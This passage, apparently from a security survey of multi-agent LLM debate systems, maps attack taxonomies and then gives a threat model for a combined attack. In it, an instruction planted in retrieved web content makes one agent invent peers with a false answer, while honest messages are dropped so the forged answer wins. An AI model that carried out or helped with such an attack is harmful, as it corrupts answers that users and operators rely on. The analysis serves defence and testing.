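
| Scheme | Planted instruction and forged votes | Lost messages |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and Du, two attack types | Prompt injection | Neither type fits |
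| Wang and colleagues | Attack on content | Attack on communication channels |
| Ferrag and colleagues | Input manipulation | Protocol vulnerability, loosely |
| Dolev-Yao model | One dishonest participant | Network attacker |
| *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* | Tool layer, one session | Coordination layer, one session |
| Hossain and colleagues | Perception | Interaction |
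| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Integrity | Availability of messages, then integrity of the answer |
| Reid and colleagues | Depends on who governs the agents | Same tier |
| OWASP Top 10 | ASI01, and ASI07 for the invented peers | ASI07, in part |
| OWASP catalogue of 17 threats | T6, and T12 for the forged votes | T12 |
| Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, additions | Context confusion and affective framing | No close match |

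Most schemes split the attack into two entries. In OWASP's catalogue, the single entry T12 covers two separate actions with different remedies, and an operator who has ticked it may not notice that there are two.

### No label for attacks that strengthen each other

None of the categories in the table records whether two attacks achieve more together than their separate effects would suggest. The seven-layer survey comes close, because it can place a paper in several cells and describes attacks on agents as "compositional". But a paper that tested an injection and a channel attack separately would occupy the same two cells as one that tested them together. Hossain and colleagues blame much of agents' insecurity on close coupling between layers, which lets a weakness in one layer spread to others, but a single attack is enough to cause that spread.

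The omission can mislead an operator who rates each threat separately. In the idealised debate described earlier, forged votes and a lost message succeed only together, so the operator would rate each as harmless and might defend against neither.

Separate categories also encourage separate tests. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt recommend delaying or corrupting messages to see whether a system keeps working, and planting malicious content in some agents to measure how far it spreads. A team could follow both recommendations without ever running the two tests together, even though it would already have built everything needed to combine them.

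Adding every combination to these lists would be impractical, because OWASP's ten entries form 45 pairs and its 17 threats form 136, too many for a list meant to set priorities. A scheme could record only pairs with a plausible link, for example where one attack delivers or hides the other, or where both shift the same vote. Each entry could give the interaction effect, which a list of single threats cannot include, or mark it as unmeasured.

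### A threat model for the debate composite

Cui and Du describe the injection half of their attack in some detail. The attacker may compromise at most (N − 1)/3 of N agents, rounded down, which allows one agent in a group of four. For the channel half, they give only the number of correct messages lost. They do not say who removes the messages or how that attacker identifies the correct ones.

If most honest agents begin with the right answer, dropping almost any honest reply helps the attacker. Choosing when to drop messages is harder, because dropping them helps most after the injection has worked. An attacker who can't read the traffic might use the size of the compromised agent's message to infer that the injection has worked, since three worked solutions are longer than one.

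With those gaps filled in, the threat model for a debate of four agents is as follows.

| Element | Debate composite |
|---|---|
| Access | The attacker can edit material that one agent retrieves, such as a web page, and can block messages on the links to at least two honest agents. No keys, model weights or access to the debate software are necessary. |
| Actions | The attacker plants an instruction that makes one agent invent peers with a false answer, then drops honest replies and lets that agent's message through. |
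| Knowledge | The attacker knows what the agent will retrieve, how the software labels peers' answers, and which network address belongs to the compromised agent. |
| Goal | The debate ends with a wrong answer or never settles on the right one. |
| Required conditions | The compromised model follows the instruction. The software passes on its message as plain text and continues when replies are missing. At least two of the three honest agents adopt the false answer, if the attacker wants it to win outright. |
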